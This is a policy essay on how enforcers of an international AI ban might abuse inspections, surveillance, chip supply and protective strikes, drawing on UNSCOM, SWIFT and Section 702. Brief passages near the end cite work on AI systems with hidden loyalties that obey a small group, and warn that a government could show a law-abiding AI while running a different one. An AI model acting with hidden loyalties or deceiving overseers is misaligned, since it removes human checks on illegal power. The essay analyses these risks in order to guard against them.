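After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up a commission called UNSCOM to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid many of them. According to Time, the inspectors, in trying to do their jobs, gradually went from monitoring to espionage.

The United States ran at least two listening operations through UNSCOM. UNSCOM had asked for one of them, in which American equipment intercepted coded radio messages between the Iraqi security services that were hiding the weapons. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes how the Americans gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the parts of the intercepts about disarmament and kept the rest. The same services also protected Saddam Hussein, and the intercepts reportedly helped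 Washington choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. American officials blamed Iraq for giving both jobs to the same people.

In 1996, American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. They also hid antennas in it that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to a Washington Post investigation that Springer summarised in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. These messages had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate. UNSCOM's leaders said they knew nothing about the eavesdropping. A White House spokesman told reporters that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM (CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*), but he would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known.

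These revelations did not end the inspections. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left on 16 December, just before the air strikes. But the scandal made it much harder to send the same organisation back. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and the Security Council replaced it a year later. UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002, so for almost four years nobody on the ground could check what Iraq was doing.

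A UN panel's main recommendations were that intelligence should flow "one-way only", from governments to inspectors, and that the UN should employ more of the inspectors directly (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries. Hans Blix, who led the new inspectorate, adopted both ideas. He said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that he would give intelligence agencies nothing in return for their help and would dismiss any inspector who also worked for one. By the time his team went in, its 270 members came from 44 countries and only 27 were American, according to The Irish Times' *Blix offers assurances on 'spies'*.

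A strict one-way rule would make it harder for inspectors to trace equipment. The Institute for Science and International Security objected that inspectors who find a suspicious machine routinely ask the government of the country where it was made who bought it. Inspectors enforcing an AI ban would need to do the same with unregistered chips. They could probably send the manufacturer a serial number without saying which building the chip was in.

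In the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, inspectors would pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the two founders would see everything that reached the technical body. This access would let China catch American cheating, so removing it altogether would be a mistake. The technical body could instead give each founder full data about the other but only a summary of compliance for every other country, since neither founder needs the floor plan of an Indian data centre to know that India is obeying the ban.

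Machines might eventually do some of the inspecting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an AI could examine a site's code and commands and report only whether the site was building a forbidden model. The paper calls this idea speculative. The host country would want to take such a device apart before allowing its use, since UNSCOM's relay equipment also looked harmless.

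### The overseer in the SWIFT programme

European governments found another way to limit a foreign power's access to their secrets. Banks around the world send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian company. Shortly after the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began secretly ordering SWIFT to hand over payment records, which it searched for people financing terrorism. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006, and many Europeans were angry that their governments had not controlled it.

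At that time SWIFT kept identical copies of its messages in Europe and the United States, so the Treasury could obtain the ones it wanted under American law. On 1 January 2010 SWIFT began processing European data separately in Europe, so the Treasury needed European consent to get it. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement that February. It accepted a revised one in July, after securing an EU supervisor who could block searches, as EDRi's *EU interim technical supervisor for EU-US Swift Agreement* (2010) recounts.

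Under the agreement, the Treasury sends each request for data to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks that it is as narrow as possible. SWIFT then supplies the data. American analysts must enter a reason for linking the target to terrorism before each search. Overseers appointed by SWIFT and one appointed by the European Commission can watch searches as they happen, ask for more justification and stop a search. The Treasury does not pass on any results until the overseers have finished their review.

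The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers the three years to November 2021. The overseers checked all 29,807 searches, questioned 697 and blocked 114 because the search terms were too broad. They finished every check within one working day. The 0.4% block rate could mean the analysts were careful or the overseers were lenient, but it at least shows that the overseers used their power. The Europeans also gained from the programme, since almost half the leads went to Europol.

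The review was less demanding. The European reviewers chose 20 searches at random and found nothing wrong with them. If 1% of all searches had been improper, a random sample of 20 would have included none of them about 82% of the time. The reviewers had to sign non-disclosure agreements, could not see some details of ongoing investigations, and let the Treasury check their report for secrets before publication. The overseers' daily work is therefore much better protection than the occasional review.

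Overseers can check only the access they are assigned to monitor. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency was reading SWIFT data directly, outside the programme. The European Parliament voted by 280 to 254 to ask for the agreement's suspension (*Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement*, 2013), but it had no power to suspend the agreement, which stayed in force. Malmström replied for the Commission that there was no indication of a violation, but added that she was still waiting for written assurances from Washington (*Statement By Commissioner Malmström On The European Parliament's Resolution*, 2013).

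An AI ban could use the same arrangement for its register of chips. An American analyst who wanted to see what a Brazilian data centre was running would have to state a suspicion, and an overseer chosen by other members could refuse the search. The Europeans won their overseer after the data had moved to Europe, so Brazil would be in a stronger position if it kept the detailed records at home and released them only for approved searches.

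### Invented and selective accusations

Besides spying to gather information, the enforcer can use an accusation to justify an attack. Article XII of the MIRI draft allows Protective Action against a country, even one that never signed, on credible evidence that it "imminently intends" to start the forbidden work.

An accused country would find it very difficult to prove that it is hiding nothing. By 1999, UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 forbidden-range missiles that Iraq had imported, but governments still disagreed over whether Iraq had disarmed. Blix expected that some uncertainty would always remain, and thought the Security Council should decide how much to tolerate. Plan A expects investigators to miss 1.5% of existing chips. An enforcer looking for a pretext could always claim that the missing chips were in its rival's territory.

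Independent inspectors can expose a false accusation, though not necessarily in time to prevent a war. On 7 March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks later.

A selective accusation is harder to expose than a false one because it is true. Suppose inspectors know of 20 equally suspicious sites, ten in countries friendly to the enforcer and ten in countries allied with its rival. If the enforcer acts against three sites, all three would be in the rival's allies by chance about one time in ten. If it acts against eight, all eight would be there by chance about one time in 2,800. Outsiders could therefore detect bias in common decisions, such as requests for inspections or refusals to license chips,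 if the technical body kept a record of the cases the enforcer ignored. Air strikes would be too rare for this test. The enforcer might also reply that the sites were not equally suspicious, and sometimes it would be right.

### Limits on Protective Actions

Article XII contains several limits meant to stop a state from using the ban as an excuse for an ordinary war.

| Limit | What an outsider could check | What depends on the acting state's judgment |
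|---|---|---|
| Credible evidence | The evidence, if the state shares it | Whether the evidence is good enough to act on |
| Necessity and proportionality | The damage | Whether something milder would have worked |
| Last resort | Whether sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN came first | Whether an emergency justified skipping them |
| Minimal harm to civilians | The number of casualties | What the mission required |
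| No annexation or permanent occupation | Who controls the territory | How long a temporary occupation needs to last |
| No regime change or wider military aims | Which targets the state hit | Why it hit them |
| An end to the action | Whether the target has given up its chips | Whether the threat has gone |

The ban on annexation is the easiest to check, because a state can't hide that it has taken over part of another country. The ban on regime change is also fairly clear in extreme cases. On 17 March 2003, for example, President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq. Anyone applying Article XII to that war could have objected before it began, without seeing secret intelligence.

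Smaller operations are harder to judge. Scher and colleagues cite the December 1998 strikes on Iraq as a precedent for Protective Actions, because the strikes were meant to weaken Iraq's ability to make forbidden weapons. But the strikes also reportedly used intelligence from the inspections to target Saddam Hussein's regime. An outsider could have seen bombs hit a security service's headquarters, but that service did hide weapons, so the attack might have been aimed at the weapons program or at the regime.

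Their other precedents include the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. The United States hit three nuclear sites in one night, which looks like a narrow action. Israel also killed senior military commanders and bombed the state broadcaster, which is hard to defend as strictly limited to the nuclear programme. Whether the strikes were necessary was much more disputed. In March, the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Supporters of the strikes replied that Iran had enriched enough uranium to build several quickly. Observers who agreed on what the bombs had destroyed could still disagree about whether the attack was justified.

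The conditions for ending an action also give the attacker a lot of discretion. The rule against permanent occupation doesn't limit how long a temporary one can last, so an attacker could keep troops at a data centre while disputing whether the target had met the attacker's published conditions.

The Executive Council reviews every Protective Action afterwards and can treat one that was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted as a violation. But Article XII sets no deadline for the review, and a founder could veto a finding against itself. The United States or China could therefore be left to judge its own compliance with every limit in the table.

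### The ban on reprisals

Parties to the MIRI draft would agree not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or respond with reprisals or sanctions. An honest enforcer needs this protection. If China destroyed a secret superintelligence project in a third country and then faced a trade embargo for it, governments would hesitate to stop the next project. The clause also lowers the risk that a limited strike grows into a war.

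But a dishonest enforcer would claim the same protection. Suppose the United States sabotaged a data centre in Vietnam on a pretext and blocked the Council's finding. If Vietnam believed that the action did not meet the requirements and imposed sanctions, the United States could accuse it of breaking the agreement. In the deterrence model, the clause reduces L, the harm that others can do to an enforcer that abuses its powers. It restrains the countries that have joined the ban and opened their data centres, while a country that never joined remains free to retaliate.

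The drafters could make the protection temporary. Other countries might promise not to retaliate for 30 days while a panel of uninvolved members examined the evidence. If a majority of the panel did not uphold the action by then, the ban on reprisals would lapse, and the targeted country and its friends could impose sanctions. An enforcer with good evidence would lose little under this rule, but it might lose more if it could not reveal its sources, so the panel would need the power to meet in secret.

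### Pressure through the supply of chips

The limits in Article XII apply to sabotage, seizure and military force. The article mentions trade restrictions only as something a state should normally try first, and it doesn't require them to be proportionate. An enforcer could therefore use trade restrictions to hurt a rival's economy without being subject to those limits.

Political scientists call this kind of power weaponized interdependence. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to grow unevenly, so that most traffic passes through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which a state uses its position in a network to gain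 a bargaining advantage over others.

SWIFT is an example of both effects. The Treasury's searches showed the panopticon effect. In 2012, as Lawfare describes, the United States and Europe also made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks. Europe had little choice when SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks again in November 2018, after President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran. The EU opposed the new American sanctions. The European overseer in Washington could block a search that was too broad, but had no say over who could use the network.

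AI chips already pass through a few hubs, and a ban would create more. Every new chip would appear in a register, go to a monitored building and perhaps need a licence to keep running. The enforcer could see from the register which industries a rival was investing in. Control over deliveries would matter even more if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a country's wealth will increasingly depend on how many AI chips it has, because AI systems running on them can do the work of skilled employees. The ban would leave existing AI legal, so countries would still compete for the chips to run it.

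An enforcer could restrict a rival's chip supply by delaying shipments, without announcing an embargo. If a country imported 100,000 chips a year and the enforcer held each shipment for 90 days to "verify" the buyer, the country would always be about 25,000 chips short. It would be hard to prove that the delay was not a genuine precaution. A treaty could reduce the shortage to about 8,000 chips by requiring the enforcer to release each shipment after 30 days unless a neutral body found specific evidence of a violation.

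Countries usually respond to this kind of pressure by building their own alternative. China, for example, has spent heavily on its chip industry since the United States restricted exports. The MIRI draft would make this harder by restricting research into better chips and ways of making them. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for the restriction, since more efficient chips would be easier to hide, but it would also tend to preserve the advantage of whichever countries control the chip supply when the ban begins. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering access to AI infrastructure to countries that join and sanctioning those that refuse, so the ban would rely on the same leverage that an enforcer might abuse.

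One remedy would be to guarantee every member that passes its inspections a share of new chips, which only a formal finding of violation could reduce. Another would be to divide control of the chip supply among countries. The Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States control different parts of it today, and each can obstruct the others. That offers some protection to a country on good terms with at least one of them, but little to a country that all three distrust.

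### Rivals who can sabotage

If rules and overseers failed, a rival might still be able to use force against the enforcer's own AI projects. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argue that no superpower would let another gain a decisive lead in AI, because the leader would either lose control of its system and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and the leader, knowing this, would not try to gain such a lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

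The saboteurs might begin by reading the developers' messages, then corrupt the training data or make chips fail slightly more often, so that the finished model performed poorly for no obvious reason. If that did not work, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling system or a nearby power station. Missile strikes on data centres would come next, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI.

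Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not protect itself against all these attacks. No defence can reliably stop hypersonic missiles aimed at a building above ground. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it. They conclude that MAIM already describes relations between the superpowers, even without a treaty. They dismiss voluntary pauses because states would break them without a threat of force.

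MAIM could keep the enforcer of an AI ban from exempting itself. If China discovered a secret American superintelligence project, it could disable the project without asking the Council. Like Plan A's kill switches, MAIM would be much less useful against smaller abuses. Smaller countries might manage a cyberattack but would have to fear retaliation. MAIM also has a looser standard than Article XII, because a state may expect sabotage whenever a rival believes that the state's project is too dangerous. The enforcer could also use that standard as an excuse to sabotage its rivals.

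The larger problem is that the enforcement tools are also good defences. An enforcer with the best surveillance could notice foreign agents near its data centres, and it could use the program that searches a rival's software for flaws to find and repair flaws in its own. It might learn from inspections which Chinese laboratories had the people and computers to attack it. If the secret project were small, rivals might not know where to attack.

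Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the enforcer values superintelligence at 100 and losing the project to sabotage at -50. Its rivals can deter it only if they have more than a two-thirds chance of stopping the project. If they can make three independent attempts, each with a 40% chance of success, they have a 78% chance overall, which is enough to deter it. If better defences reduce each attempt's chance to 20%, the total falls to 49%, and the enforcer gains on average by going ahead.

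Hendrycks and colleagues compare the danger of strong defences to that of missile defence in the Cold War, when a country that could shoot down its enemy's missiles might have been tempted to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to leave themselves largely undefended, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest similar understandings not to fortify data centres. Satellites could check part of such a promise, since digging a huge underground site takes years and involves moving a lot of earth.

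The rest would be harder to check. A government would not promise to leave flaws in its software, because criminals would use them too, and a rival could not measure that government's cyber defences without attacking them. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also depended on both countries continuing to want it. The United States withdrew in 2002, when it was far stronger than Russia and wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited.

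## What would protect the enforcer's own citizens?

A country that the enforcer mistreats may be able to respond using its hackers, diplomats or chip factories, but an American programmer or a Chinese graduate student would have to rely on domestic law. An AI ban would also give both governments new reasons to watch such people.

### What enforcement would require at home

Under the MIRI draft, each government would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and move the smaller ones into monitored buildings. Nobody could move chips without giving 14 days' notice and getting the technical body's approval. Throwing away a broken chip would require a certificate of destruction. Scher and colleagues suggest that police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch people who build secret clusters.

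The research ban would intrude more on individuals. Nobody could do, fund or teach banned research, and governments would monitor other research classed as "controlled". Each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who broke the rules. Besides the interviews by American and Chinese officials, the technical body could track where people with relevant experience worked. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe, and they raise the idea of treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also cite a gentler precedent for tracking jobs, an international centre that from 1994 helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work so that they had less reason to sell their skills.

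The number of people under observation would depend on how broadly each agency set its criteria. Scher and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people are critical to frontier AI, about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and around a million work for the most relevant hardware companies. Millions more know the basics. An official who feared missing someone would have a reason to keep adding people.

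Monitoring would also widen if a research ban failed. If algorithms kept improving by a factor of three each year, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years, and to about half of one after three. Governments would then have to think about monitoring consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Avoiding this would be part of the reason for restricting thousands of researchers.

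### Why foreign partners might not object

China would want to know whether the United States was secretly training a forbidden model, because such a model could threaten China. It would have no similar reason to care if the FBI used the American chip register to find out who ran an anonymous website. It might even welcome close surveillance of Americans, since this would make it harder for a private American company to cheat.

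For any plan that spreads power, there is a similar one that leaves more of it with the governments carrying out the plan, and those governments negotiate the terms. A commenter under the critique *AI 2040* made this point about Plan A, which would require AI companies to delete some of their customers' conversations. The commenter asked why China would insist on that version when it could have the same deal without the privacy.

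Governments criticise each other's abuses. China, for example, publishes a yearly report on human rights violations in the United States. But neither country would be likely to give up a working AI ban over such complaints. The European Union won overseers in the SWIFT agreement, but they protect payment data that comes from Europe, not data that comes from America. A partner country would have more reason to worry if an American president used the enforcement tools to escape elections and courts, because that president could also break the treaty more easily. By then, though, the partner might be too late to help American citizens.

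### The dispute over surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for intensive policing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, and asked what would happen if one ball were a technology that let almost anyone cause mass destruction. Among billions of people, a few would use it, so a society could survive only if it could stop nearly all of them beforehand, which Bostrom called preventive policing. In an extreme version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious.

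Bostrom did not recommend building this now. He warned that a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way, and suggested that it should work only with the consent of several independent parties. An AI ban needs much less surveillance than Bostrom's example as long as dangerous training takes thousands of chips, but it would need something closer to that if a laptop were enough.

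The critic in *AI 2040* thinks Plan A would expose people's lives even without wearable cameras. Governments could tap the cables in data centres and read what passed through. If people come to use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, this would reveal almost everything they do. Plan A would guarantee deletion of customers' conversations on up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, with a weaker guarantee on another 100 million. Up to 100 billion more would have no such protection, so only about a tenth of one per cent of the computing power would be covered by either guarantee. The critic adds that a government would face kill switches for breaking the deal on AI development but no comparable penalty for dropping the privacy rules.

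One of Plan A's designers replied that surveillance would probably be worse without the plan, because fewer companies and countries would control frontier AI and the public would know less about it. The designer also conceded that Plan A would still work with far more private use, which suggests that the low limits aren't worth their drawbacks. The designer accepted that governments might start with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version, but asked whether any alternative would prevent that.

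Scher and colleagues defend their own draft in a similar way, by comparing it with a race that could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. The comparison is convincing about how long a dictatorship might last, because dictators can fall when soldiers change sides, and a ruler with an army of obedient machines would not have that problem. It is less reassuring about how long citizens would be exposed to the risk, because a ban might last for decades. To use invented numbers, if enforcement powers had a 0.5% chance each year of turning a democracy into a dictatorship, the risk over 30 years would be 14%. At 2% a year, it would be 45%. Safeguards good enough for a five-year emergency might therefore not be good enough for a long ban.

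The safeguards that Scher and colleagues mention include multilateral control, narrow grants of authority, and transparency. Multilateral control would do little for citizens whom the other governments had no interest in protecting. The other two look more useful, but the draft leaves them mostly to each country's own law, apart from confidentiality rules and protection for whistleblowers.

### Chips and prescription drugs

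Scott Alexander thinks people who warn of a surveillance state greatly exaggerate what Plan A would require. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he compares the plan's chip rules to American rules for controlled drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government, accept inspections and prove they are secure. Pharmacies also record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Doctors and patients find the system very annoying, but a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14 and most other people never notice the rules.

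Chip factories, their customers and data centres would face similar paperwork. Alexander guesses that the chip industry's regulatory burden would rise from about average to the 95th percentile of American industries. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, because the regulated chips cost around $40,000 each. A cheater using consumer devices would need to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model.

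The comparison works well for factories and sales records. There are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and larger companies own them. But the drug databases have been abused. In 2013, a Utah detective investigating thefts of drugs from ambulances searched the prescription records of 480 fire-service employees without a warrant. Prosecutors charged two of them with prescription fraud and later dropped the cases. Utah began requiring a warrant in 2015. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra expects the same "function creep" from controls built into chips, which could let governments monitor or shut down any computing they found inconvenient.

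Inspecting chips could also invade people's privacy in a way that counting pills does not, because someone with access to a data centre might see customers' medical questions, business plans and private letters. Plan A's inspectors would need to check what the chips were doing without reading such things, and engineers have not finished the equipment for that.

Alexander contrasts the Xanax rules with the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug-sniffing dogs. Plan A would register chips, much as the Xanax rules do for the drug, but the MIRI draft would ban some research, which is closer to the ban on cocaine. A few people can work on an algorithm at home, so the police would have to rely on informants, undercover work and perhaps intercepted messages. The drug comparison is therefore a much stronger argument for registering chips than for banning research.

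Alexander also concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and leave out the parts that spread it. After 2030, the plan would stop companies from training new models that anyone could download. To compensate, its open-research rules would let companies in many countries build comparable systems. A government could easily adopt the ban without the open-research rules, especially since AI companies would lobby to keep their secrets. A treaty could prevent this by refusing a training licence to any company that had not published its methods, but the United States and China could agree to drop that condition.

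Alexander points out that the Trump administration introduced several chip rules in January 2026, including identity checks on the customers of chipmakers' customers, and that hardly anyone objected. He takes this as evidence that Plan A's critics are inconsistent. It is also evidence that a government can extend its control over chips without much public debate.

### Searches under Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows how a power aimed at foreigners can affect citizens. Congress passed it in 2008 so that intelligence agencies could make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), a special court approves the programme and its search rules for up to a year at a time but does not approve each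 target.

The agencies had 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When one of these targets emails somebody in Chicago, the agencies collect both sides of the conversation. The FBI can then search the collection for an American's name without a warrant. An AI ban would create similar records. Inspectors checking whether a foreign group was renting American chips for forbidden training might also see what American customers were doing, and the police would probably ask to search those records.

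FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches in the early 2020s, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, journalists, members of Congress and crime victims. One analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, but only eight of the search terms had a strong enough foreign connection to satisfy the FBI's search rules. The surveillance court called the violations "persistent and widespread" but kept approving the programme.

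A software change did a lot to reduce the searches. Until 2021, the FBI's system included Section 702 data by default, and afterwards staff had to choose to include it. Searches for Americans fell from almost three million in 2021 to 119,383 in 2022, though one investigation of Russian hackers accounted for more than half of the 2021 number. The government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives 57,094 for 2023 and 5,518 for 2024.

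Congress wrote stricter search rules into law in April 2024. With limited exceptions, it also barred the FBI from searching the data solely to find evidence of a crime, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*. The Record reported that searches rose again to 7,413 in 2025 and that the FBI's letter to Congress did not explain why. Goitein (2026) warned in testimony to Congress that the real number might be much higher because the FBI had failed to track all its searches. The 2024 law also expanded the reach of the surveillance by letting the government compel help from many more kinds of company.

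Reformers want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches data collected under Section 702 for information about Americans. CSIS's *Section 702* replies that the government does not need a warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can get a suspect's tax returns in a tax-fraud case. But the tax example partly supports the reformers, because federal prosecutors need a judge's order to see a tax return in most investigations of non-tax crimes. Congress tightened those rules in 1976, after President Nixon tried to use tax records against his opponents.

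### What Congress did in 2026

The 2024 law extended Section 702 only until April 2026. An amendment requiring a warrant had failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. When the deadline arrived, Republican leaders tried to pass a five-year renewal and then the 18-month renewal President Trump had demanded. They lost both votes and settled for a ten-day extension, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026).

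On 29 April, the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 for three years, with tougher criminal penalties for abuse and a written statement for each search about an American (ABC News, *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate declined to take up the bill, and Congress moved the deadline to 12 June, with the House voting 261 to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). A further extension failed, and Section 702 lapsed. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) attributes a collapse in Democratic support to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to run the office that oversees the intelligence agencies.

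The surveillance continued anyway, because the court had approved another year of it in March and the law lets collection continue until that approval expires on 17 March 2027. According to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), companies still had to hand over messages, although some lawmakers worried that companies would challenge this in court. In November, intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore the law. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to add it to the annual defence bill, and senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress took over.

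The deadline helped reformers defeat two renewals, but they did not win a warrant requirement, and the government could keep collecting for nine months after the lapse. Even a complete victory would protect only Americans, because the warrant requirement would not apply to searches about foreigners.

### Fewer officials to refuse

Officials sometimes stop surveillance that courts and legislators know nothing about. In March 2004, James Comey, standing in for a sick attorney general, refused to certify that a secret NSA programme was legal. President George W. Bush renewed it anyway, but changed it after Comey, the director of the FBI and other officials prepared to resign. A few months later, the surveillance court allowed much of the halted surveillance to resume, so the refusal had only limited success.

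*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has traditionally needed soldiers, police officers and civil servants, any of whom might refuse, delay or warn the public. If AI systems do their work, the leader needs only systems that follow orders and a few people to run them. Each step towards replacing people with AI could have a respectable reason, such as saving money or responding faster to an attack. The paper also warns about systems with hidden loyalties, and about a small group having sole access to the best AI for cyberattacks, military planning or weapons design.

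Mass surveillance used to need many people. In 1989, the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people, one for every 180 inhabitants, and had even more informants. If an agency enforcing an AI ban wanted to follow the 70,000 people who attend AI conferences, and each analyst could follow 20 of them, it would need 3,500 analysts. If software read all 70,000 people's messages and referred one person in a thousand to a human, four analysts would be enough. A president could choose those four for their loyalty and then add journalists to the people being watched.

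A halt would prevent some of the dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe, but an agency could still replace analysts with narrow tools. The danger would be greater under Plan A, because its far more capable AIs could eventually replace almost any official.

### Domestic safeguards

Most of the available remedies need judges and legislators whom the government cannot replace at will. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, so these remedies would give a Chinese researcher little protection. The American system offers more protection, but it also has gaps.

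Courts have trouble helping people who do not know that the government is watching them. In 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not prove that the government had collected their messages. In a decision released in January 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that the FBI needed a warrant for some of its searches, but let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. A law implementing an AI ban could require the government to notify people within a fixed time after searching their records, and could let them sue without first proving secret facts.

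Separate agencies could make abuse harder. The office that keeps the chip register could have no police powers, and detectives could have no direct access to the register. An outside board could supervise both. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests something similar for a government project to build human-level AI. Congress would empower a board to block major decisions, a separate audit team would examine the project's risk management, and staff could raise objections through a formal dissent process that had to resolve them. Congress would have to protect such a board from the president. In January 2025, Trump removed three members of the board that reviews surveillance programmes for their effect on privacy, leaving it with too few to function.

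Congress could also restrict what officials may do with the records. A rule that chip records may be used only to enforce the ban would forbid a search like the Utah detective's. But legislators can suspend such rules when people most need them. In 1942, Congress lifted census confidentiality, and the Census Bureau later gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington. The safest limit is to record only what inspectors need, such as who owns a thousand chips, and to leave out information such as which political groups the owner supports.

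Audit logs can show who searched for what, if the agency cannot avoid or edit them. The FBI has run searches that were not tracked, so another body should control the logging software. It would be better still to check each search before officials see the results, as the SWIFT overseers do. Those overseers handled more searches a year than the FBI ran on Americans in 2025, so workload is a weak objection to independent approval. A warrant, however, would require stronger evidence than the overseers ask for and would block more searches.

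Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse illegal orders, even from a head of government. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Law-Following AI*, which warns against "AI henchmen" that would break the law for their employers. An AI clerk that demanded a judge's order before every search would not fear losing its job. But somebody would have to tell it what the law allowed, and an AI that accepted the government's secret interpretation of Section 215 would have collected Americans' phone records without objecting.

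Most of the narrow tools allowed under a halt could not make such judgements. A program that finds data centres in thermal images cannot tell whether its operator has a lawful reason to examine a building, so a person or an older general-purpose model would have to approve the request first. Plan A's more capable AIs could understand the law well enough to refuse unlawful requests by themselves. Citizens would still need independent experts to test the systems the police actually used, because a government could show the public a law-abiding version and run a different one.
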